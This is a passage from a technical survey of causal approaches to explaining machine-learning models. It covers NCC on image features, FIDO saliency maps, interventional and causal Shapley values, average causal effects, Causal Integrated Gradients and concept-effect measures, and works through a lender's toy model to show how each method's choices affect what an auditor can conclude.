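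Montagna and colleagues add that such exact coincidences are very rare among additive-noise models. They tested CSIvA, not NCC, but argue that most methods of this type approximate the same quantity. Their result still contradicts the hope Lopez-Paz and other colleagues expressed in 2015 that learning from data would greatly reduce the need to state assumptions. Whoever generates the training data makes those assumptions, even if nobody writes them down. A comparison in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) similarly found that strong results on synthetic data did not guarantee good results on real data.

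### Twenty kinds of object

For the image experiment, Lopez-Paz and colleagues used photographs from MSCOCO, a large public collection. Each photograph they used showed at least one of twenty kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats, chairs and people. One network computed 512 feature scores for each photograph, and a second network used those scores to compute a score for each kind of object.

For "car" and one feature, each photograph is a point on a scatterplot, with the feature's score on one axis and the car score on the other. NCC classifies the scatterplot as causal or anticausal. Repeating this for all 512 features and 20 kinds of object takes 10,240 scatterplots. Because many features have nothing to do with a given object, the researchers first retrained NCC with some shuffled scatterplots, in which the two variables were unrelated, labeled ½. This version also scored 79% on the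 Tübingen pairs.

To find out which features respond to the object, they blacked out everything inside its box and measured how much each feature score changed. With *f*ⱼ as the feature's score on photograph *j* and *f*ⱼᶜ as its score when only the context is left, the object-feature ratio is

*s*ᵒ = Σⱼ |*f*ⱼᶜ − *f*ⱼ| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ|

A high ratio means the feature changes a lot when the object is removed. Blacking out everything outside the box gives a corresponding ratio for context.

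For each kind of object, they compared the 1% of features with the strongest anticausal scores and the 1% with the strongest causal scores, about five features in each group. The anticausal group had the higher average object-feature ratio for all twenty kinds. With the top 20% of features, this held for sixteen. Context showed no consistent pattern. The result disappeared when they ranked the features by correlation, or by its absolute value, instead of by NCC.

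They calculate the probability of a twenty-out-of-twenty result by chance as 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. This calculation treats the twenty kinds as independent coin tosses, but they all use the same 512 features, and many photographs show several kinds at once. The true probability is therefore higher, though the pattern is too regular to dismiss as luck.

The experiment shows only that NCC's outputs are associated with whether features lie inside or outside the box. Lopez-Paz and colleagues conclude that NCC must have separated causes from effects, which would confirm both hypotheses, but they had no independent record of which features were anticausal. The failure of plain correlation rules out the possibility that NCC just picks out the features most strongly tied to the object. Other differences in the shape of the scatterplots could still explain the pattern. For instance, features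 that respond to the object itself might give noisier scores when the object is large, whatever causes what in the scene.

Confounding is another difficulty, because the retrained NCC has labels for *X* → *Y*, *Y* → *X* and no relation, but none for a common cause. Common causes are frequent in photographs, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over confounding or over how the photographs were selected. In a preliminary run on pairs of objects, the strongest relations they found included "bus causes car" and "television causes sofa". By their definition, the first means that cars would tend to disappear if someone removed the buses, but a more natural explanation is that a busy street brings both.

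Later work offers only slight confirmation. One sentence in an appendix to *Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (2022) reports that a rebuilt NCC again gave higher anticausal than causal scores on MSCOCO images. That paper used photographs of six kinds of object, chosen in look-alike pairs such as giraffes and elephants, so it only partly repeats the finding. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) builds the idea of causal dispositions into a new network module, but the module computes conditional probabilities between feature maps and does not use NCC. The paper describes the idea as more primitive than an approach based on interventions, though possibly the only option when little is known beforehand.

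### Repainting parts of an image

Chang and colleagues ask which region of a photograph would most change a classifier's output if something else had been there. Earlier methods addressed the same question by covering the region with grey, blur or random colour. But a classifier trained on natural photographs may respond strangely to a grey patch, in which case its response reveals little about how it treats ordinary images.

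Their method, FIDO (short for "Fill-In the DropOut region"), replaces the region with plausible content. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, fills the region using the rest of the photograph. If *x*ᵣ is the masked region of the photograph *x* and *x*₋ᵣ is everything else, the new content comes from the conditional distribution p(*x*ᵣ | *x*₋ᵣ).

A mask *z* records what happens to each pixel, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "replace". If x̂ is the generative model's version, the classifier receives

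φ(*x*, *z*) = *z* · *x* + (1 − *z*) · x̂

Chang and colleagues measure the classifier's confidence in a class *c* by its log-odds, *s* = log p(*c*) − log(1 − p(*c*)). They then take two ways of finding the important pixels from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal. The smallest deletion region is the smallest part of the photograph whose replacement brings the score down. The smallest supporting region is the smallest part that keeps the score up when everything else changes. Written to fit those descriptions, the two quantities to minimise are

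- deletion: average of *s*(φ(*x*, *z*)) + λ × (number of pixels replaced)
- support: average of −*s*(φ(*x*, *z*)) + λ × (number of pixels kept)

where λ sets how heavily size counts. (The published equations attach the two size penalties the other way round. Under the paper's own definition of *z*, that would reward replacing the whole photograph in the first case and keeping all of it in the second.)

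Trying every mask is impossible, since *U* pixels allow 2^*U* of them. FIDO instead learns a probability θ for each pixel, as in dropout, which switches parts of a network off at random. Every θ starts at 0.5. At each step, the method draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, runs the classifier, and adjusts θ to lower the chosen quantity. After 300 steps, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, the values of θ form the explanans. In the supporting version, FIDO nearly always keeps a pixel with a high θ.

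Chang and colleagues used the supporting version for most of their experiments because the deletion version produced more stray marks. They suspect that lowering a score is too easy, because their classifier chose among a thousand classes and a small odd change to an image can push it towards any of the other 999. Raising the score for one class is harder to do by accident.

Suppose a classifier gives a full "chicken" score if it finds either a beak or a farmyard. The beak takes up 100 pixels and the farmyard 5,000, and the generative model fills gaps with neutral content. The smallest supporting region is the beak, because those 100 pixels are enough for a full score. The smallest deletion region is the beak and the farmyard together, because removing only one leaves the score unchanged. An auditor who saw only the supporting map would see a red patch on the beak and might conclude that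 the classifier ignores the background, even though it would also label an empty farmyard a chicken.

### How well the maps performed

Their best in-filling model was CA-GAN, a network that earlier researchers had trained to complete images. On 1,971 photographs, Chang and colleagues used the share of each map that fell outside the hand-drawn box around the object as a rough measure of stray marks. This share was smallest for maps made with CA-GAN.

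Another test used 1,533 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They replaced pixels in order of importance on each map and counted how many it took to lower the score by a given amount. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest, but CA-GAN also supplied the replacement pixels, which they concede favours maps made with it. They point out that FIDO with two other context-based fillings also beat the versions with grey, blur or noise, so the advantage can't come entirely from using the same model twice.

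The remaining comparisons cover all 50,000 photographs in a standard validation set. For localisation, a program draws the smallest box that contains the important pixels, and the result counts as an error unless the box overlaps sufficiently with one drawn by a person. The saliency metric crops the photograph to the program's box and runs the classifier on the crop. Smaller crops and more confident classifications give lower scores, and lower is better on both measures.

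| Method | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as the box | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Box in the centre | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Gradient heatmap | 52.1% | 0.577 |
| Grad-CAM (a heatmap from gradients at a late layer) | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| FIDO with blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO with CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Human-drawn box | 0.0% | 0.392 |

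FIDO with CA-GAN scores best on the saliency metric, better than the human-drawn box, but it does worse at localisation than a box placed in the centre regardless of what the photograph shows. Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO picks out only the few pixels the classifier needs, including pixels of the surroundings, so its maps need not fill a large human-drawn box. In one of their examples, the map for a tench, a freshwater fish, highlights part of the net around it. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the test on 1,971 photographs. If the classifier uses the surroundings, a correct map should extend beyond the box, which would count as a fault in that test.

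A further comparison on 1,000 photographs tested the effects of the in-filling and the search method separately. On the saliency metric, where lower is better, FIDO with CA-GAN scored −0.092, FIDO with blur scored 0.763, and an older search method with CA-GAN scored 0.535 at its best setting. Good in-filling and the search over random masks are therefore both necessary for the result. None of these tests used a classifier known in advance to rely on particular features, so they measure how compact and effective the maps are, not whether the maps show everything the classifier relied on.

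### What each paper lends to the claim

Putting the two methods through the Handbook's own questions fills in the causal row that Palacio and colleagues left empty:

| | NCC | FIDO |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Feature and object scores from many photographs | One photograph, a classifier and a generative model |
| What comes out | A direction for each feature and kind of object | A probability for each pixel |
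| How | Classify the scatterplot with a network trained on artificial pairs | Search for a small region that keeps the score high |
| Why: causal reading | The object's presence causes the feature's presence, or the reverse | Keeping this region is enough to keep the score high |
| Level | World | Model |

Freiesleben and König advise researchers to state whether they want to explain a model's prediction, the real quantity it predicts, or some element inside the model. NCC's verdicts concern the real scene and cannot describe how the classifier reached its decision. The network computes its "car" score from the features, so inside the software any influence runs from feature to score, and every anticausal verdict would be false as a statement about the model. Lopez-Paz and colleagues do not present the verdicts that way. They treat the scores as stand-ins for real objects and say that blacking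 out pixels is not an intervention on the scene.

An NCC result could support a requirement about which features a detector *should* use. A developer might require, for example, that a car detector rely on effects of a car's presence, since those should stay with the car when the road changes. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that anticausal features may help to locate objects regardless of context, and that a developer could build NCC into a network's training. They tested neither idea. Even if NCC's 79% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs carried over to image features, about one result in five would be wrong, and someone would still have to experiment on the detector to find out which features it uses.

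FIDO comes closer to what the Handbook needs. Like LIME and SHAP, it intervenes on the model, but it is designed to keep the altered inputs realistic, and it takes its result directly from the classifier instead of from a linear approximation. By the Handbook's standards, this is better evidence than LIME provides. But FIDO contains no structural causal model of the scene, so the improvement comes from a better image generator rather than from causal theory.

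The missing model matters most for the auditor who wants to know whether her classifier ignores the background. Suppose she keeps the chicken and lets a generative model replace everything else. The generative model draws from p, and since most photographed chickens stand in farmyards, it will usually produce another farmyard. In the toy classifier from earlier, with score min(*g*, 1) + *b*, the new picture might have *g* = 2 instead of 3, so the score would stay at 2 and the classifier would pass. If she had pasted in a lake, with *g* = 0, the score would have dropped to 1. Conditional replacement can also make a feature seem to matter when the classifier doesn't use it.

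Chang and colleagues say that their method is limited by the quality of the generative model and will improve as such models do. A better model would make the images more realistic, but it would only paint farmyards behind chickens more reliably. The auditor needs the do-operator, which deliberately breaks the usual link between chickens and farmyards, even though the result is a scene rarely found in photographs.

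FIDO's map can therefore support the narrower requirement that, for this photograph, the marked region is enough to keep the classifier's score high when the generative model repaints the rest. A developer might set this requirement for a bird classifier that has to work when branches hide part of the bird. To show that the classifier does not depend on the background, she would have to choose the region and the replacements based on the requirement before running any search.

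## Which input features made the model give this output?

When a model scores a short record, an auditor can ask how much each entry contributed to the score. Researchers usually answer with feature attribution, which assigns a number to each input feature. In most methods, these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and some reference, such as the average prediction. SHAP, one of the methods for which the *XAI Handbook* gave no causal interpretation, uses Shapley values as these numbers.

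### Sharing out a prediction

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 for players who earn a payout together. Let the players join the game one at a time, and credit each player with the rise in the payout when she joins. Her Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining. To apply the rule to a prediction, we treat the features as players and let *v*(*S*) be the prediction when we know only the features in the set *S*. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

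φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties that together uniquely determine this formula. The values add up to the whole difference to be explained. A feature that never changes *v* gets zero, and two features that always change it equally get equal values. The values for a weighted sum of payouts are the same weighted sum of the values for each payout.

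These properties hold for any *v*, but choosing *v* is the difficult part. A model that expects seven entries can't run on three, so choosing *v* includes deciding how to fill in the other four. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution.

### Three ways to fill a missing entry

Suppose a lender's model uses records with two entries. Employment, *x*₁, is 1 if the applicant has a job, and health, *x*₂, is 1 if she is in good health. The model ignores health, and its score is *f* = *x*₁. Half of all applicants have jobs, half are healthy, and the two entries agree for 90% of applicants. One applicant has a job and is healthy, so her score is 1, while the average is 0.5. The attributions for the two entries must therefore sum to 0.5.

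Most of the calculation is beyond dispute. If we know nothing about her, the prediction is the average, 0.5. If we know that she has a job, it is 1, whatever we know about her health. The only open question is *v*({2}), the prediction when we know only that she is healthy. There are three common ways to compute it:

- **Conditional expectation**, E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S], averages the score over applicants who share the known entries. Since 90% of healthy applicants have jobs, *v*({2}) = 0.9. FIDO's in-filling of photographs follows the same rule.
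- **Intervention on the model's inputs** keeps the health entry at 1 and copies the employment entry from an applicant picked at random, healthy or not. Half of all applicants have jobs, so *v*({2}) = 0.5.
- **Intervention in the world**, E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)], is the average score if something made every applicant healthy. If good health causes people to have jobs, and this accounts for the whole link, *v*({2}) = 0.9. If instead having a job makes people healthy, or a third variable such as childhood poverty affects both, employment stays at 50% and *v*({2}) = 0.5.

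With *v*({2}) = 0.9, averaging over the two possible orders gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3 and φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

With *v*({2}) = 0.5, the same sums give φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0.

| Rule for the missing entry | Employment (*x*₁) | Health (*x*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Intervention on the model's inputs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervention in the world, if health causes employment | 0.3 | 0.2 |
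| Intervention in the world, if employment causes health | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervention in the world, if a third variable causes both | 0.5 | 0 |

### Should an ignored feature ever get credit?

Under the conditional rule, health gets 40% of the credit for a score that doesn't depend on the health entry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard this as a mistake. In their more extreme version of the example, the two entries always agree, and the ignored feature gets 0.25, half the credit. So under this rule, a nonzero attribution does not imply that the model depends on the feature.

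They attribute the mistake to confusing observing a value with setting it. To avoid it, they distinguish an applicant's true features from the entries typed into the model. Changing the health entry changes neither the applicant nor the employment entry, so the remaining entries keep their usual joint distribution. On this view, E[*f* | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)] is the average that the second rule computes. Computing it requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not whether health causes employment.

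Janzing and colleagues applied this argument to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined *v* by conditional expectation. This is hard to compute, so their software approximated it by filling in the missing entries without regard to the known ones. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that researchers who estimated the conditional expectation more accurately had therefore made SHAP worse.

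They also ran tests on linear models, where they took the true contribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Across 1,000 random models with three features, and again with ten, SHAP's unconditional averages came closer to this quantity than the conditional ones did. The same happened with models trained on smartphone sensor data. However, for a linear model this quantity is exactly the Shapley value under the unconditional rule, so the tests can show how far apart the two rules are in practice, but not which one is right.

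### Records that no applicant could have

The main objection to intervening on inputs, which Palacio and colleagues raised against LIME and SHAP, is that it creates unusual records. When the lender keeps "healthy" and draws the employment entry at random, half of the resulting records describe healthy people without jobs, but only 10% of real healthy applicants are jobless. If every healthy applicant in the data had a job, these records would describe a kind of applicant that the model was never trained on. An attacker can also exploit a model's responses to such records to hide what the model does.

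Heskes and colleagues report two attempts to avoid the problem. Aas and colleagues argued that attributions can be wrong when the method treats strongly correlated features as independent, and they used the conditional rule instead. Frye and colleagues also conditioned on the known entries, to keep explanations close to the data. Conditioning is difficult in practice because it requires estimating how every set of missing entries depends on every set of known ones.

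The conditional rule also makes the auditor's job harder. Suppose employment and health always agree in the data, and a rival lender's model is *g* = *x*₂, which scores applicants on health alone. The two models then agree on every past applicant. The conditional rule assigns 0.25 to each entry for both models, so the auditor can't tell which lender uses health. Intervening on the inputs instead gives (0.5, 0) for *f* and (0, 0.5) for *g*. The difference matters for an applicant who has a job but is ill, because *f* gives her a 1 and *g* gives her a 0.

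Testing a ban on using a feature therefore requires records where that feature's value differs from what the other features would usually predict, even if such records are rare. The objection that these records are unusual is stronger when someone wants to know *how much* a feature mattered, because the answer is then an average that can include the model's responses to people who don't exist. There may be no requirement that depends on those responses.

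### When causes in the world count

Heskes and colleagues accept that a Shapley value should use interventions, but they reject the distinction between an applicant's features and the entries in her record. Under that distinction, a feature gets credit only for its direct effect on the output, so a genetic marker that raises a patient's risk through a dozen measured symptoms would get no credit if the model used only the symptoms. They think this differs too much from how people assign causes.

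The main example in "Causal Shapley Values" is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. The paper assumes that the season affects the weather and compares two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature, about 13 °C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. Attribution by intervening on the inputs explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

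Heskes and colleagues find the second kind of explanation more natural, citing psychological research in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They didn't ask users, and they say that user studies should check whether the explanations meet people's needs. The seasonal explanation seems more useful for someone deciding whether to stock more bicycles in December, but it adds a complication for someone checking whether the software uses the thermometer reading correctly.

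Causal Shapley values also split into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the average change in the prediction when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the other unknown features stays the same. The indirect part comes from the change in that distribution. If health causes employment in the lender's case, the whole 0.2 for health is indirect, because health affects the score only through employment.

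How much credit to give a root cause is partly a matter of convention. Frye and colleagues average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. Under interventions in the world, this gives health 0.4 and employment 0.1 if health causes employment. Heskes and colleagues found that restricting the orders makes the result fragile. In their example, a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets ¼. But if we assume that the first input comes before the second, even with a causal effect of zero, the first gets 0 and the second gets ½.

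As with the hospital's scanner records, more data on applicants would not show the lender which of the last three rows of the table applies. Users of Heskes and colleagues' method must therefore supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For features that share a place in the order, they must also specify whether the features influence each other or have a hidden common cause. Even with a complete causal diagram, some interventional quantities may not be identifiable.

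### Matching the attribution to the requirement

Suppose the lender is required to use a model that does not read health. Intervening on the inputs is the right test, and it assigns zero to health. The conditional rule assigns it 0.2, so an auditor who relied on that number would accuse the lender of using an entry that the model ignores.

Now suppose the requirement is "health must not influence the score by any route". If health causes employment, the model breaks this requirement, because making people healthier would raise their scores through their jobs. World-level intervention detects the violation by assigning health 0.2, while intervening on the inputs assigns health zero and misses it. If employment causes health, or childhood poverty causes both, improving an applicant's health would leave her score unchanged, so the model complies.

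| Requirement | Suitable rule | If health causes employment | If employment causes health, or a third variable causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must not read health | Intervention on the model's inputs | Health gets 0: met | Health gets 0: met |
| Health must not influence the score by any route | Intervention in the world | Health gets 0.2: broken | Health gets 0: met |

The conditional rule gives 0.2 under every causal structure, so it can't show whether either requirement is met. It does reflect a real difference between groups, since healthy applicants score 0.9 on average and ill applicants score 0.1.

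We can trust these conclusions because we know the model's formula. Otherwise, an attribution of zero for one applicant doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. For example, if a linear model uses age, intervening on the inputs still gives age an attribution of zero for any applicant of exactly average age. Effects can also cancel out in the averaging. A simpler way to test whether a model uses the health entry is to switch that entry in many records, as with the hospital's scanner entry.

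The size of a Shapley value also needs careful interpretation. If health causes employment, making everyone healthy instead of ill would raise the average score from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect of 0.8. The Shapley value is only 0.2, because it starts from the overall average of 0.5 and counts health's contribution in only one of the two orders. A requirement that sets a maximum permitted influence should therefore specify the comparison, such as healthy against ill.

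### What common attribution methods compute

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices, including what replaces a missing feature. They recommend that researchers report these choices along with the results.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
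| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, covering parts of an image |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity the method passes back through the network's layers | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

Different choices often lead to different answers. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically. The methods may be estimating different quantities, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them has a bug.

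Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, shows how these choices work. The user picks a reference input *b*, such as a black image or a record full of zeros, and moves in a straight line from *b* to the actual input *x*. The attribution of feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × (average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line)

where *F* is the model. The attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*). Averaging along the line reduces the problem that the ordinary gradient had with the toy chicken classifier, where grass no longer affected the score once there was enough of it. The line passes through pictures with little grass, where the gradient for grass is not zero.

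Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associational quantities and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Like the Handbook's verdict on LIME and SHAP, this is right about causes in the world but misleading about what causes the model's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that integrated gradients has an unambiguous causal interpretation, as the average effect of raising one input very slightly at each point on the line from the baseline to the actual input. Sarpong and Commey themselves describe filling in omitted features from a reference distribution as "a hard intervention".

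### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, set out to build an attribution method from causal principles. They treat the network as a structural causal model in which each layer's equations compute the next layer. Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden layers and leaves a direct equation from inputs to output. The average causal effect (ACE) of setting input *i* to the value *a* is then

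ACE = E[*y* | do(*x*ᵢ = *a*)] − baseline

where *y* is the output. The baseline is the average of the first term as *a* varies evenly over the input's whole range. The method therefore needs no reference record of zeros, although it still compares *a* with an artificial mixture of values.

The calculation assumes that inputs don't cause one another, though they may share a hidden cause. Setting one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as in Janzing and colleagues' approach. For the lender's model, the average score is 1 when the employment entry is set to 1. The baseline is 0.5, so employment has an ACE of 0.5. Health has an ACE of zero. Model-level Shapley attribution gives the same values.

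The two methods can differ when inputs interact. In the network whose output is 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1, setting either input to any value leaves the average output at ½. Both inputs therefore have an ACE of zero, although together they fully determine the output. Each input's Shapley value is ¼ when the output is 1. So a feature can have an ACE of zero even when the model uses it.

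Chattopadhyay and colleagues want this averaging because it separates a feature's effect from the values of the other features. Their example is the function *ab* with the reference (2, 2). Integrated gradients assigns about 3.5 to *a* for the input (3, 5), but about 51 for (3, 100). They call this misleading because *a* is 3 in both cases. But raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when *b* is 5, and 100 when *b* is 100. Someone asking about one particular output needs to know about this dependence on *b*, though someone who wants an overall summary of the model may prefer the average.

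Running the network on the full training set for every value of every input would be slow, so they approximate the result. They start with the average input record, set *x*ᵢ to *a*, and compute the output there. They then add a correction that combines the network's curvature at that point with the covariances of the other inputs. A further shortcut reduced the time for a computation on a handwritten-digit network from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. The derivation assumes a smooth network, but the network in their first experiment used units whose activation function has a sharp corner. They also fit a polynomial to the effects at several values of *a*, which gives a curve for each input instead of a single number.

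Their most informative experiment used long simulated sequences in which only the first three entries determined the correct label. A network learned to label them with 98.94% accuracy. ACE gave the third entry a score of zero, while integrated gradients gave it about 0.2. To see which was right, the researchers replaced each entry with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none. The network did not use the third entry, even though it was part of the correct rule, so ACE's score was correct. This is good evidence because the check intervened on the model directly.

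An experiment on flight recordings is less convincing. A network learned to predict an aircraft's movements, and the attributions for one abnormal landing showed strong effects in the seconds before a sideways acceleration. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that this matches the official report, which lists a slippery runway and late braking as causes. But the report describes what happened to the aircraft, and the network could predict the movement from signals other than those that caused it. A correct attribution would then not match the report.

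In the flight network, each prediction becomes part of the next input, which breaks the assumption that inputs don't affect one another. The researchers handled this by rerunning the network after each intervention to let later inputs change. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) instead defines separate direct and indirect effects for features that cause one another. The direct effect comes from changing a feature while holding the features it causes at the values they would have had at the baseline. The indirect effect comes from holding the feature at its baseline and changing only the features it causes. If health causes employment, changing an applicant from ill to healthy has a direct effect of zero on the lender's score and an indirect effect of 0.8.

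### Causal Integrated Gradients

Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, propose a faster way to account for causes in the world. Their method (CIG) keeps the line from reference to input but divides the credit along it differently. It works as follows:

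1. The user supplies a causal graph of the features, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
2. For each feature with causes in the graph, the user trains a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the feature from those causes.
3. CIG moves from the reference to the input in small steps, 100 in most of the experiments, and computes the model's gradient at each step.
4. At each step, it splits a feature's movement into the part that the surrogate predicts from the causes and the remainder.
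5. The feature keeps the credit for the remainder, and its causes get the credit for the rest.

In symbols, the attribution of feature *i* is

Rᵢ = ∫ (∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ)(∂*x*ᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫ (∂*F*/∂*x*ⱼ)(∂*x*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ)(d*x*ᵢ/dα) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and the sum covers the features that *i* directly causes. The term d*x*ᵢ/dα is the full movement of feature *i*, and ∂*x*ᵢ/∂α is the movement that its causes don't explain. An extended version also tracks effects that pass through two features, one after the other.

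This example uses the lender's model with the average record (0.5, 0.5) as the reference, and assumes that health causes employment. A surrogate fitted to the data predicts employment as 0.1 + 0.8 × health. As the record moves to (1, 1), health rises by 0.5, which explains 0.4 of the 0.5 rise in employment. CIG therefore gives health 0.4 and employment the remaining 0.1, still a total of 0.5. Under the same causal assumption, causal Shapley values averaged over all orders gave health 0.2. Both methods give health some influence, but a maximum set for one would not suit the other.

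CIG can also give zero to a feature that the model uses. Suppose another lender's model adds the employment and health entries, and employment always equals health because health fully determines it. The surrogate then predicts every change in employment from health, so health gets all the credit and employment gets none. Michiels and colleagues describe such a result as correct, because employment contributes nothing beyond what health already explains. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model doesn't use the employment entry. Michiels and colleagues warn that CIG is true to the data rather than to the model, and that it isn't meant for debugging a model's peculiarities.

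The results depend on the supplied graph. Michiels and colleagues assume that each feature is the sum of what its causes predict and a remainder. A hidden common cause can distort this split. In their tests, removing or reversing true arrows made the results worse, while adding false ones had little effect. A false arrow between correlated features could still distort the results. For example, if childhood poverty causes both health and employment, and the lender wrongly draws an arrow from health to employment, the surrogate will learn the same slope of 0.8, and CIG will give health 0.4 instead of zero.

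Michiels and colleagues simulated datasets with 100 to 1,000 features and trained a linear model on each. They calculated how setting each feature in the simulation would change the model's output, then compared these true effects with the attributions. For features without causes of their own, CIG's ranking matched the true one almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. CIG ran in minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. The setup suited CIG because the noise was additive and both causal methods were given the true equations, but CIG performed almost as well with a surrogate that had to learn the equations.

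A harder test used simulated cells with about 2,400 genes each. Some of these genes produce transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each cell had developed, then checked whether the attributions picked out the transcription factors that drove the simulation. CIG did this best, but it had the simulator's actual gene regulation network, which the competing methods lacked. Causal Shapley values could have used the same network but were too slow to include. To address the concern that access to the network explains the result, Michiels and colleagues show that CIG's attributions also follow the changes each cell is going through.

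Their last dataset consists of real blood cells from eight lupus patients and has no true graph to compare against. Some of the cells had received interferon-β, an immune signalling protein, and a network learned to recognise them from the activity of 6,941 genes. The researchers took a causal graph from a curated database and removed 399 of its 12,136 arrows to eliminate loops. As a stand-in for the truth, they used transcription factors that a separate program had identified as responding to interferon. CIG's score for ranking these factors above other genes was two to three times as high as those of integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks.

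CIG did worse than the other two methods at finding genes whose activity differed clearly between treated and untreated cells. Depending on the cell type, these genes made up 34% to 52% of its ten highest-ranked genes, compared with 94% to 100% for the other methods. Michiels and colleagues explain that the regulators at the top of the chain rarely change much in activity. This is plausible, but CIG moves credit up the graph by design, and transcription factors are the genes with arrows leading out of them. Some of its advantage could therefore come from favouring transcription factors in general. A stricter test would compare transcription factors that respond to interferon with those that don't. Michiels and colleagues recommend the rankings only for choosing candidate genes for laboratory experiments.

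## Does the model rely on a particular concept?

The lender's records had an entry for health, so an auditor could change that number and see what happened to the score. Photographs and texts have no such entries. A classifier receives a photograph as pixels and a review as tokens (words or pieces of words), but requirements are about things like skin tone, the background of a scene or the food in a restaurant. No single pixel stands for skin tone. In a restaurant review, "cold" may describe the soup, the waiter or the room, and a reviewer can complain about the food without using that word.

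A heatmap over pixels leaves most of the interpretation to the reader. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to judge whether people look young, and applied the heatmap method Grad-CAM to two of its decisions. The maps highlighted a man's chin and the area around a woman's eyes. An auditor can't tell from them whether the network responded to stubble, wrinkles or the shape of the face. Concept-based explanations are meant to avoid this problem by measuring how a model responds to properties that people have names for.

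### A direction for "farmyard"

Been Kim and colleagues introduced one of the best-known concept-based methods, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in 2018. To apply it to the chicken classifier, a user collects photographs with and without farmyards and runs them through the network. At a chosen layer, each photograph *x* produces a list of numbers *a*(*x*). A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of lists, and its coefficients *v* give the direction in which the numbers tend to move when a farmyard is present. The network's sensitivity to the concept is then

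∇*g*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *g* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the "chicken" score. This is the rate at which the score changes for a very small step in the farmyard direction. The TCAV score is the share of test photographs for which the sensitivity is positive.

Because the score is a share, it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A score of 1 means that a small step raises the "chicken" score for every photograph, however slightly. The direction *v* can also be wrong. If most of the farmyard photographs contain chickens, *v* will point partly towards chickens, and the network's response to chickens will look like a response to farmyards.

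### The causal concept effect

To separate the two, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the estimand with interventions:

CaCE(*C*, *f*) = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *I* is an image, *f* is the classifier's output, and *C* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The causal concept effect is the average output if someone put the concept into every image, minus the average output if someone removed it from every image. Leaving out the do-operator gives the correlational version, ConExp, which compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't.

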